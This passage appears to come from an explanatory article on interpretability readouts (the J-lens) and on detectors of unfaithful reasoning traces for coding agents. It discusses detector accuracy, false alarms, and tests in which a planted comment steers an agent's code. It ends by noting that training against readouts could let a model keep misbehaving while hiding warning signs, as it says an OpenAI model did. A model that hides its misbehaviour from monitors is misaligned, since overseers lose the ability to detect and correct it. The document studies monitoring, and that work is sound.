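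A more basic problem is that the detector mostly uses activations from a model that didn't write the trace. Wang and colleagues ran existing traces, most of them written by other models, through Qwen or Llama. For those traces, the activations may show a resemblance to other unfaithful traces, but they can't show what the original model computed as it wrote. Only the FaithCoT-Bench traces that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself could come close to allowing a comparison between a model's explanation and its internal activity.

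None of the collections contains programming tasks, and the detector was less accurate on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested it on another without retraining, it kept 88 to 90 per cent of its score. At that rate, an average score of 0.72 would fall to about 0.64, and the detector would lose about a third of its lead over guessing.

Even the higher-scoring detectors would raise many false alarms if unfaithful traces were rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 85 per cent of faithful traces and 85 per cent of unfaithful ones, and 100 of a developer's 1,000 traces are unfaithful. It would flag 85 unfaithful traces and 135 faithful ones, so about six in ten flagged traces would be false alarms.

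### What a display for programmers would need

A coding tool could avoid VERITAS's main problem by reading the agent's own activations while the agent works. To do this, the tool's maker must run the model or have the cooperation of the company that does. For Claude, Anthropic would have to compute the readouts on its servers and agree to release them. Its reasons for withholding reasoning traces might also apply to the readouts, which could reveal some of what the traces contain.

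Speed is a smaller obstacle. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the standard software for the J-lens suggests estimating it from about 100 prompts, and Nanda reports good results with ten prompts of 128 tokens. Developers must repeat the estimate for each new version of a model. Once the lens is estimated, reading one layer takes one multiplication by J_ℓ and the scoring step that the model already performs for every token it writes.

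The amount of output is harder to manage. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the tool lists ten words for each token at each of 64 layers, the developer gets 1.28 million words. *U-Space* reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, but that would still produce 20,000 words. Since programmers in the highlighting study wanted few marks, a display might show only the strongest words at an edit or a command.

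These words also have to be useful for programming. A developer who sees "ERROR" beside a line knows where to look, but would have to interpret "realistic". The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it would have trouble with "boundary condition" or a variable called `free_shipping_threshold`. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes work on extending it to longer expressions.

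Developers would also need to know whether a word describes something that influenced the edit. A test could again plant a comment recommending `not total < 50`. If the word "comment" appeared as the agent wrote that unusual line, researchers could remove the word's activity pattern in many runs and an equally strong, unrelated pattern in others. If the agent went back to `total >= 50` mainly in the first set of runs, the word would describe something that had influenced the code.

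No coding agent appears to offer such a display yet. The existing tools are research software, mostly for open-weight models. Anthropic has published code for the J-lens. It also worked with Neuronpedia, a website for examining models' internals, to publish a demonstration that includes Qwen 3.6 27B. *JLence*, an independent reproduction, runs on an Apple laptop with 64 GB of memory and covers small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. Someone who runs an open-weight coding model could build a display from these tools, but a Claude Code user could not apply it to Claude. Nanda wants to use the method to audit Google's Gemini models, mainly to generate hypotheses, and expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

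### Whether a readout is just another account

One could object that these displays would replace one doubtful account with another. The J-lens approximates a complicated calculation with a single average over unrelated texts, and presents the result as words that seem to describe thoughts. A developer who has learned to distrust a model's explanation that it "carried the 1" has no obvious reason to trust the word "manipulation" in a J-lens display.

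Researchers can test a readout of a model's activations by intervening. When the readout shows "spider", for example, they can replace the corresponding activation pattern, and the model's answer changes predictably. They can't test Claude's statement about carrying the 1 this way, because it doesn't identify a pattern to replace. These tests are convincing for the words researchers have tested, but a display would contain thousands of untested words. A successful test of "spider" in a question about spiders is little evidence about whether "manipulation" is accurate in a coding session.

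Interventions can also mislead. Nanda points out that removing a J-lens vector removes only part of the concept. Using a stronger intervention to compensate also strengthens whatever else the vector contains. The behaviour may stay the same because another path in the model produces it. If the behaviour changes, the pattern mattered, but other influences may have contributed too.

Readouts have one advantage over explanations, because a model doesn't learn to produce them by imitating human accounts of how people think. Training can still change them. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. Afterwards the model behaved dishonestly less often in tests, and "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readouts during the tasks. If a company instead trained a model until its readouts looked good,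 the model might keep misbehaving and lose only the warning words, as OpenAI's model did when researchers penalised what it wrote in its reasoning.
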